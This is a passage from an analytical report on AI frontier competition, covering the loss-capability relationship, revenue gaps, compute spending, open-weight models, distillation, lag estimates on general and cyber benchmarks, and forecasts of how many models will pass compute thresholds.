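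The figures also show large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pre-training loss leaves out, as Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that, within that period, the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast from April 2024.

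Open-weight models allow a more direct test, because anyone can measure their loss on the same text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with the same pre-training loss. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. So roughly half of the progress may come from something loss does not capture. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

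The evidence undermines the inference that a small gap in loss means a small gap in capability, but it does not show that followers must fall behind. If reinforcement learning is cheap to copy, it could help followers close the gap in capability even while they are behind in loss. Gundlach and colleagues said they were unsure whether their model would hold once developers trained on more than human text.

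A second finding conflicts with the idea that leaders are running out of room to improve. If compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, the scaling relation predicts that loss falls by less each year. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A sudden increase in compute, or better algorithms or data, could explain the change.

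The faster trend covers less than a year at one developer, though, and OpenAI says that its sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might result from how the data were measured. If the acceleration is real, its effect on followers depends on the cause. Followers may get better algorithms within months through leaks or by rediscovering them, but they would have to pay for a larger training run themselves. Outsiders can't yet compare the leaders directly, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different code.

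### What a small lead is worth

A small gap in capability can come with a large gap in revenue. The leading Chinese developers were only four to six months behind the frontier in mid-2026, yet Anthropic and OpenAI each had more than 40 times the revenue of any of them that only develops AI. Customers probably pay a great deal for the last few months of progress, since many Western companies' reluctance to buy from China is unlikely to explain such a large difference by itself.

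Fogelson and colleagues describe an extreme case, a government contract that goes entirely to whichever model scores best, even if the models are almost identical. Most AI markets are not like that, because buyers differ in what they need and often use several models. A leader's advantage on any particular task also shrinks quickly. The price of a newly available capability has been falling by a factor of about 75 a year, so a developer has to keep producing new ones to keep charging high prices.

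Revenue is a better test of the dispute than any benchmark, because leaders can keep multiplying their training budgets only if revenue grows fast enough to pay for them. Fogelson and colleagues call it a "singularly important metric". If revenue stops growing fast enough, the difference in compute between leaders and followers may itself begin to shrink.

### Why cheaper training can raise spending

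Soon after DeepSeek released its cheaply trained R1 model in January 2025, Epoch AI argued that spending on compute would rise even as algorithms improved, both in real terms and as a share of the economy. Many commentators had expected better algorithms to let the leaders spend less.

Others had already made this prediction, citing the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Epoch AI thinks the analogy is weak. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total energy use, because the extra demand it creates cancels only part of the saving. The outcome depends on the market. More efficient use of water has often increased consumption, while better fuel economy in cars mostly just saves money.

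What decides it is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch to AI from other things, such as human labour, when AI gets cheaper. In the standard textbook case,

spending on AI ÷ spending on everything else ∝ (relative price of AI)^(1−σ)

Suppose the price of AI falls to a quarter of its current level. If σ is 1.5, buyers increase their use of AI eightfold relative to other things, and relative spending on it doubles. If σ is 0.5, they only double their relative use, and relative spending halves. If σ is 1, the increase in use offsets the lower price, and AI's share of spending stays the same. Economists call AI a gross substitute for other goods when σ is above 1 and a gross complement when it is below 1.

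Epoch AI gives two reasons to think that σ is above 1 for now. The first is the performance effect, which is that better algorithms make a very large training run more worthwhile because it produces a better model. This holds only for improvements that work at large scale, as Epoch AI expects the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3 to do. Distillation mostly helps followers reproduce what already exists. The second reason is that AI can replace other inputs, above all labour. American employers spend about 60 per cent of GDP on labour and about 0.6 per cent on computing hardware, so spending on hardware could grow a hundredfold if AI becomes able to do most jobs.

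The historical evidence is suggestive but weaker than Epoch AI makes it sound. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly, so efficiency does not always reduce spending. But efficiency may not have caused the rise, since investors might have invested more anyway after seeing what larger models could do. The prediction has held up, however, as the leaders' compute spending is still growing fast nearly two years after R1, which was supposed to reduce demand for chips.

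This rebound affects the number of frontier developers more than the saving that causes it does. A leader that cut its budget when training became cheaper would be easier to catch, but one that triples its budget puts the follower in the worst row of the earlier table, unless the follower can find investors willing to triple its budget too.

The argument fails if the market saturates. American spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of GDP in 2000, as computers became vastly cheaper. The share fell after the dot-com crash, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI compares this with mobile phones, since hardly anyone needs a second one. If AI stalled at roughly the level of a good chatbot, and everyone who wanted a chatbot had one, a method that halved the necessary compute would mostly halve spending on compute.

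Saturation, the point beyond which customers stop paying for improvements, would work much like the performance ceiling that Pilz and colleagues describe. Leaders would have no reason to keep raising their budgets, and followers would have time to reach that point. In the example, if the leader froze its budget at $27 billion after three years, a follower still spending $100 million would remain about four years behind, but the leader's four-year advantage would be worth much less. There was little sign of saturation in late 2026, when leading developers' revenue and compute spending were both still multiplying every year.

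## Open weights, distillation and fine-tuning as cheaper routes to capability

A firm can get close to frontier capability without a frontier training run. It can download an open-weight model, distil a stronger model into a weaker one, or fine-tune an existing model by training it further. The cost ranges from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars. In 2026 the result was typically four to ten months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. But somebody else has to pay for the original training, so these routes increase the number of firms that have a capability much more than the number that could develop the next one.

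### Downloading a model

The parameters of an open-weight model usually cost nothing. The licence for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, allows commercial use, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The user still needs enough chips to hold the model in memory. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, has about 750 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the user needs at least ten. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz (2026), needs at least 35.

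Most users can avoid this expense by paying a hosting company per token. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, and anyone with the chips can host the same model for less. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the cost of a simulated cyberattack that used 100 million tokens at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

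A single consumer graphics card can only run much smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a finding from August 2025 that such models were a year or less behind the frontier.

### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers, and trains a second model to predict them token by token. The stronger model is called the teacher and the other the student. In the original 2015 method, the student also learned from the probability the teacher assigned to every possible output. Commercial services mostly return only text, so developers today usually have less information to train on.

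Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens of text are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. At GLM-5.2's output price, that much text would cost about $18,000. Training a student model with 14 billion parameters on it takes 6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about ten days at 40 per cent of peak speed.

However, the student must already have had some training. DeepSeek used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as students, and Epoch AI estimates that the 14-billion-parameter version took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the distillation used.

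The students acquired different amounts of R1's ability, depending on their size and the subject. The table gives scores on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and very hard science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
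| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model solved most of the MATH problems but did little better on GPQA than random guessing among four answers. The GPQA results suggest that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, though a developer that looked only at MATH would conclude that the factor was in the hundreds.

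Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation also cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of its method. A several-fold saving would not make up for the compute that followers lack. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

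Distillation could still shorten the delay considerably. In the earlier leader-and-follower example, effective compute at the frontier grows 12.3 times a year, so a tenfold disadvantage puts a follower 11 months behind. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three to five, the delay falls to three to six months. Chinese developers lag by close to that much, but their own better algorithms could also explain that lag.

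American developers say that Chinese competitors have distilled their models on a large scale without permission. OpenAI made the accusation on 12 February 2026 and Anthropic on 23 February, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited roughly 16 million requests from 24,000 accounts. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1.

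In November the Republican chairs of two US House committees went further, concluding in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Beren (2026) disagrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He accepts that a stronger model's outputs give a student model a useful start in reasoning, but thinks they are far from the main cause of Chinese progress.

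Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* supports Beren's view with a specific case. Z.ai attributes that model's gains to reinforcement learning on more tasks and in more environments. Copying a teacher model's answers doesn't give a developer the teacher's training environments or the software to run them at scale. This is Z.ai's own explanation, and it doesn't rule out distillation at an earlier stage. Still, it suggests that American firms wouldn't stop Chinese progress by blocking every suspicious account. They could slow it, particularly by keeping their strongest models from the public.

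### Fine-tuning and further training

Further training can cost anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of dollars. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model takes a few thousand dollars of compute. Reflection ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips for four weeks, or about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $21 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Reflection trained its own base model, but a firm that applied the same training to a downloaded model would spend a similar amount.

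A small amount of fine-tuning can adapt a model to a company's documents or customers but leaves its general ability roughly unchanged. A larger effort can achieve much more. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same pre-trained model as GLM-5.2 and announced it only two months later. It overtook Kimi K3, which has nearly four times as many parameters, on many benchmarks. Interconnects suspects that GLM-5.3 is a narrower model than the best American ones, and the flagship GLM models cannot process images.

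The main requirement beyond compute is a supply of tasks whose results software can check. Interconnects reports, citing several sources, that American data companies sell training environments with such tasks to Chinese developers. If so, firms behind the frontier can buy some of what they can't get by distilling other models.

Developers also build on each other's published work. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 uses a version of DeepSeek's method for reducing the computation that long texts require. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays a stronger claim, that DeepSeek supplies a near-frontier base model and other Chinese developers close the remaining gap through post-training. The claim is second-hand, and it doesn't fit Z.ai well, because Z.ai has trained its own models since 2021. But if it is true of some other Chinese developers, China has fewer independent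 sources of frontier models than its number of developers suggests.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Measuring the lag in months requires a rule for when an open model has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test this, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

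This gave an average lag of four months, the latest such figure for general capability. The rule favours open models, because one that is probably worse can still count as equal. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. That is about seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

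Epoch AI warns that even these figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models* measures the difference on 17 benchmarks. On each, the lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, reached several scores 4.3 months before DeepSeek's R1. The recent lag was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The lag was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since.

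The private figure has its own problems. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Benchmark operators also don't test every model, so somebody has to judge whether an untested model would have reached the threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, made most of those judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them.

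Both methods measure the age of the closed models that today's open models can match, so they don't show how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. That could take longer after a jump like the one in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record by 5 points.

Governments have paid particular attention to cyber capability, where attackers could use an open model without supervision. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated company networks, including one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it had few simulated networks, and they lacked active defenders. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found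 the same model equal to a four-month-old closed model in cyber capability but only to a six-month-old one overall.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the newer GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on that index. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before. Both models can build complete software attacks unaided. That comparison suggests a slightly shorter lag, but doing the same kind of task is a looser standard than matching a score.

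AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports the most recent test. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the frontier of closed models in June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

| Test | Open-weight model | Comparison | Lag in months |
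|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | Best available, January to May 2026 | Past closed frontier | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, general capability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | Several | First closed model to reach each score | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | Several | First closed model to reach each score | 8–10 |
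| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Past closed frontier | 6–7 |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 (5 to the release of the weights) |

The cyber results don't show a clear trend. AISI's tests put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026, and AISI thinks the lag has stayed about the same since. Epoch AI's October figure comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't mean the lag has grown again.

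All these lags measure the time between release dates. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Release dates therefore understate how far followers trail the closed developers in building models. They are still appropriate for the access count, since nobody outside a firm can use its unreleased models.

### Who pays for the open models

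Chinese companies release most of the strongest open-weight models but earn much less than the American leaders. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports annualised revenue of $2.4 billion for Alibaba's AI business, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, about $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. Even with ByteDance's $4 billion, the total is about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

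Developers whose models are free to download still make money in several ways. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, got 85 per cent of its revenue from installing models on customers' own computers, and MiniMax got 71 per cent from consumer apps, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). Developers also sell access to models they host, and Alibaba can profit indirectly when customers use its cloud. Zhipu and MiniMax were far from covering their costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, as the article's title suggests.

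Investors and the Chinese state cover much of the difference. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that by late June, Z.ai's share price had risen by more than 2,000 per cent since the listing. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers receive subsidised compute, as well as money from state investment funds and state-owned shareholders. In Interconnects' view, benchmark rankings directly affect Z.ai's share price, which gives the company a strong reason to tune its models for public tests.

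American companies that use these models pay almost nothing towards their cost. The House investigation looked at three firms: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. These models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had used 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operations for each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything.

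The committee chairs see this as a dangerous dependence. Their evidence is mixed, because DoorDash's estimate that replacing a Chinese model would take six months applied to only one model inside a larger system. Examples from three companies also can't establish how common such use is across the economy. But they do show that the developers' revenue is a poor measure of how many firms use their models.

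### Whether open release will continue

These companies may stop giving their best models away. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source "the path forward" in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta had reportedly decided to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after R1's success. Epoch AI expects such decisions to depend on government strategy, business incentives and the beliefs of chief executives, all of which can change quickly.

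Some restrictions have already appeared. The House Homeland Security Committee says that new licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Chinese state policy still favours an open-source ecosystem with international influence, so open release will probably continue for now, though perhaps with longer delays and stricter terms.

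If releases of open models stopped, users would keep the models they had already downloaded. More users could gain access to those models' capabilities as hardware got cheaper, but the models would fall another month behind the frontier every month until someone else paid for a new open model.

### What these routes do to the counts

When a developer publishes the weights of a model like GLM-5.3, everyone who can rent about ten H100s immediately gains access to it. Hosting companies also make it available to people who couldn't rent even one. This doesn't increase the number of developers able to train such a model from scratch, and few of these users will legally become providers, since that generally requires substantially modifying the model.

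Distillation and further training create new models, so they can make the number of developers look larger than it is. A hundred firms that fine-tune Qwen may produce models with different strengths, but they all depend on Alibaba for the next base model. There is a stronger case for counting Z.ai separately, because it pre-trains its own models and can improve them without waiting for another firm's release. Even so, Z.ai spends far less on compute than the leaders, and its GLM-5.3 model reached a level of cyber capability in August that closed developers had paid to reach the previous winter.

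## Forecasts of how many models will pass a fixed compute threshold

Fine-tuning or distilling a model usually takes far too little computation to push it over a legal threshold. The number of models above a fixed threshold therefore depends mainly on how many large training runs developers do themselves. In spring 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecast about 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI forecast about 235 above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Both forecasts use the same Epoch AI database of notable models, so neither independently confirms the other.

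### From total compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning start with all the computation that AI will use in a year and work down to individual models. They had two estimates of how fast the total grows. The compute that went into the notable models of 2017 to 2023 grew 6.3-fold a year. Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, has growth of only 3.4-fold a year. In Dean's forecast, the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year and the share of it in use for AI grows 1.5-fold. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective:

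0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

They then estimate that training models for release takes 40 per cent of this compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving users and running research experiments.

The next step divides the training compute between large and small models. Kumar and Manning found that the division had followed a fairly regular pattern since 2017:

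A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's training compute as a fraction of the year's largest run, and A(m) is the share of all training compute that went to models of that size or smaller. The exponent k was between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute use 90 per cent of the total, models between a hundredth and a tenth use 9 per cent, and so on. In 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it used about 90 per cent of that year's total training compute of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP.

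To turn these fractions into actual sizes, Kumar and Manning also need the largest run's share of the year's training compute. Their program then draws random model sizes in each range until the models have used up that range's compute, and counts how many exceed each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times with different growth rates, exponents and shares.

### The largest run's share

The largest run's share of all training compute is a rough measure of how concentrated frontier development is. If the share is 50 per cent, at most two developers can carry out a run that large. If it is 5 per cent, up to twenty can, provided that each trains only one such model.

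GPT-3 used 46 per cent of the training compute of 2020's notable models, Google's Minerva used 15 per cent of 2022's, and the largest model of 2024 used about 10 per cent of that year's. Kumar and Manning drew this share from a range of 5 to 50 per cent, centred on about 16 per cent. At that share, six developers could each train a model of the largest size. They favoured low values because they expected more firms to start training models that large, and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals. xAI later trained the largest known model, but by April 2026 Mistral was about sixteen months behind the frontier.

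Suppose that developers use 10^27 FLOP for training in a year and that k is 1. If the largest run uses 50 per cent of that compute, its size is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of that size use 9 × 10^26 FLOP in total and average about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP each (the geometric mean of the range), so there are about six of them. If the largest run uses only 5 per cent, its size and the average are both a tenth as large, and there are about 57 models within a factor of ten of the largest.

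A less concentrated market therefore has more but smaller models. In this example, none of the 57 would pass 10^26 FLOP, while several of the six would. Less concentration raises the number of models above a threshold well below the frontier, but can lower the number above a threshold close to it. Kumar and Manning's results show this effect. When they drew the share evenly from the whole range, which raises its typical value, the median number of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 fell from 165 to 137, but the median above 10^28 rose from 3 to 4.

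### Kumar and Manning's results

The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

A simplified version of the model explains the shape of this growth. When k is 1, every tenfold range of compute below the largest run contains about the same number of models, roughly 15 a year in the median forecast. The number of new models above a threshold each year is then about

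15 × log₁₀(largest run ÷ threshold)

If the largest run quadruples every year, its logarithm rises by 0.6, so each year brings about nine more new models than the year before. The 10^25 medians in the table increase by 22, 32, 40 and 48, which is close to this pattern. The total therefore grows by more models each year but by a smaller percentage, nearly doubling in 2025 and rising by about 40 per cent in 2028.

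Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run will hardly change from 2025 to 2028. Their median is 14 to 16 in each year, with 90 per cent intervals that run from 6 or 7 to between 25 and 35. This stability is nearly an assumption of the method. In the example above, doubling the total compute would double both the compute available and the size of the models, so their number would not change. The number depends only on k and the largest run's share of all training compute, and Kumar and Manning drew both from the same ranges in all four years. If the market became so concentrated that this share reached half, only five or six models would be within a factor of ten of the largest run.

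The totals are more sensitive to some assumptions than to others, as these alternative forecasts for the end of 2028 show.

| Assumption | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| Total compute grows 3.7-fold a year | 150 (88–268) | 64 (34–123) |
| Total compute grows 4.9-fold a year | 195 (115–363) | 101 (58–189) |
| Training gets 90% of compute in 2025 and 70% from 2026 | 221 (132–380) | 105 (59–183) |
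| Smaller models get more of the compute (k between 0.5 and 0.7) | 359 (205–637) | 113 (63–196) |

The last row matters most for regulation at 10^25 FLOP. The database covers small models poorly, so Kumar and Manning tried correcting for this by giving them more compute, which more than doubled the median for 10^25. They also tried a milder correction, with k between 0.7 and 0.9, but the paper gives the same results for it as for the larger training share. Those results almost certainly belong to the larger training share, because their median of 46 models for 2024 is twice the main forecast, as expected if training got about twice as much compute. The paper therefore has no usable figure for the milder correction, which may well be more realistic than the stronger one.

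### Testing the method on 2020 to 2023

Kumar and Manning checked their model by using it to "predict" the counts for 2020 to 2023. All the actual counts were inside the 90 per cent intervals. For 2023, the median predictions were 4 notable models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 above 10^24, and the actual counts were 4 and 19.

They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, which seems too strong. They chose the ranges for k and for the largest run's share after looking at data from the same years, which gave the model an obvious advantage. Some of the intervals are also so wide that the actual counts were unlikely to fall outside them, such as the interval of 36 to 128 for models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023. The medians were less accurate near the frontier. There were 19 models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2021 and 16 in 2022, while the median forecast was 9 in both years.

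The result for 2024 is a somewhat better test, because Kumar and Manning did not use that year's data to estimate how compute is divided between models. Their median estimate was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI found 24. But they set the size of the largest training run to match GPT-4o, the largest model in the database for that year, so the result does not test whether their method can predict that size.

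### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI starts its May 2025 projection by estimating the compute used in the largest training run from investment in the computing cluster, hardware price-performance and the length of the run. At the start of 2025 a leading cluster cost about $3 billion. An H100 chip with its share of servers and networking cost $24,000 to $48,000. At the midpoint of that range, $3 billion bought about 83,000 chips. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed for 100 days, they would perform about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. That is reasonably close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025.

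The other three inputs determine how many smaller models there are: the number of notable models a year, the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the distribution of compute across models since 2010. Epoch AI adjusts the top of this historical distribution to match the assumed number of models near the frontier, then draws models from it at random and counts those above each threshold.

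Epoch AI varied three of the six inputs to create three scenarios. All the inputs in the table are for 2030.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster | Notable models in the year | Models within a factor of ten of the largest run | Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | about 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

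In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction, but AI progress disappoints and investment levels off. Only one or two developers keep up that level of spending. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon, and many developers can afford to train near the frontier.

Epoch AI originally assumed larger clusters, costing $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, but reduced them after calculating how much electricity all the training runs would need. Even so, training in the aggressive scenario would take about 700 gigawatts in 2030, while most projections put the demand of all AI data centres at around 100. That much capacity seems unlikely to exist by then, so 528 is better read as an extreme than as a likely outcome. The median scenario would need about 50 gigawatts, which is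 demanding but possible.

For the next year or two, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP depends heavily on how many are near the largest run, because 10^26 is near the frontier. By 2030 the frontier will be far beyond 10^26 in all three scenarios, so the number of models near the largest run will hardly matter, and the total number of models and the distribution of compute will matter much more. Using the distribution from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the count by a factor of two.

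Hardware price-performance and the length of training runs made little difference in Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis, which compares the low and high ends of each input. For these two inputs, the ends differ by a factor of 3 to 10, while the largest cluster in 2030 costs about 33 times as much in the aggressive scenario as in the conservative one, so the result doesn't show that cheaper hardware has little effect. Run length could also matter more than the analysis suggests. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Compute would then grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster.

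The projection covers only notable models, which is its biggest known gap. In May 2025 there were at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 counted as notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. The method would count only those 84, about a quarter of the total. At 10^26 FLOP the gap was small in 2025, because almost any model of that size was notable. But by 2030 the largest runs in the median scenario will be more than a thousand times larger than that, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP may attract as little attention as one trained with 10^23 does now. The true number in the median scenario could then be well above 235.

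On the other hand, Epoch AI assumed that the number of notable models with known compute would grow by 18 per cent a year, but the recorded total of all notable models has recently fallen. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counts 119 for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. Part of the fall comes from delays in adding models to the database. A later version of the same chapter raises the American count for 2025 from 50 to 59 and the Chinese count from 30 to 35. The number of models is probably not falling as fast as the first figures suggest, but there is no sign of 18 per cent growth.

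Epoch AI also tested a simpler version of its method on past data. Predictions for 2024 from data up to 2022 were off by an average of 5 models across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. An error of 5 is small for a count of 200 but large for a threshold that only a few models have passed.

Epoch AI's median forecast is about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2027, while Kumar and Manning's is 47, with an upper limit of 81. The two forecasts' headline figures understate this difference because they are for different dates and thresholds.

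### How many models have passed so far

Only two models had passed the fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than 40 such models in 2023 alone, according to Rahman and colleagues. They also calculated that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Grok 3 was the first known model to do so, a couple of months later than projected.

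Epoch AI has the most complete public list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In November 2026 it had 33 models from 12 developers, but its newest entries were from mid-2025. More than half of the models came from OpenAI (eight), Google (six) and Anthropic (five). Only Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI has since published estimates above 10^25 FLOP for at least three newer models: Grok 4, GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The estimate for Grok 4 is also above 10^26. The table adds these three and compares the totals with the forecasts. The mid-2025 forecast is halfway between the medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025.

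| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning's median, mid-2025 | 34 | 3 or 4 |
| Epoch AI's list, mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| The list plus three later models | 36 | 3 |
| Kumar and Manning's forecast, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Epoch AI's forecast, start of 2027 | not given | about 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) |

Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 FLOP was almost exactly right up to mid-2025. Since then the known totals have fallen far behind both forecasts, mostly because the count stopped. The 36 known models include none of the leading closed models of 2026, since nobody has published estimates of their training compute. If the five American developers with the most chips had each trained two or three further models above 10^26 FLOP since mid-2025, the total above that threshold would be 13 to 18, which is towards the low end of Kumar and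 Manning's interval and above Epoch AI's conservative scenario. That much training is quite plausible given the computing capacity these firms had at the end of 2025.

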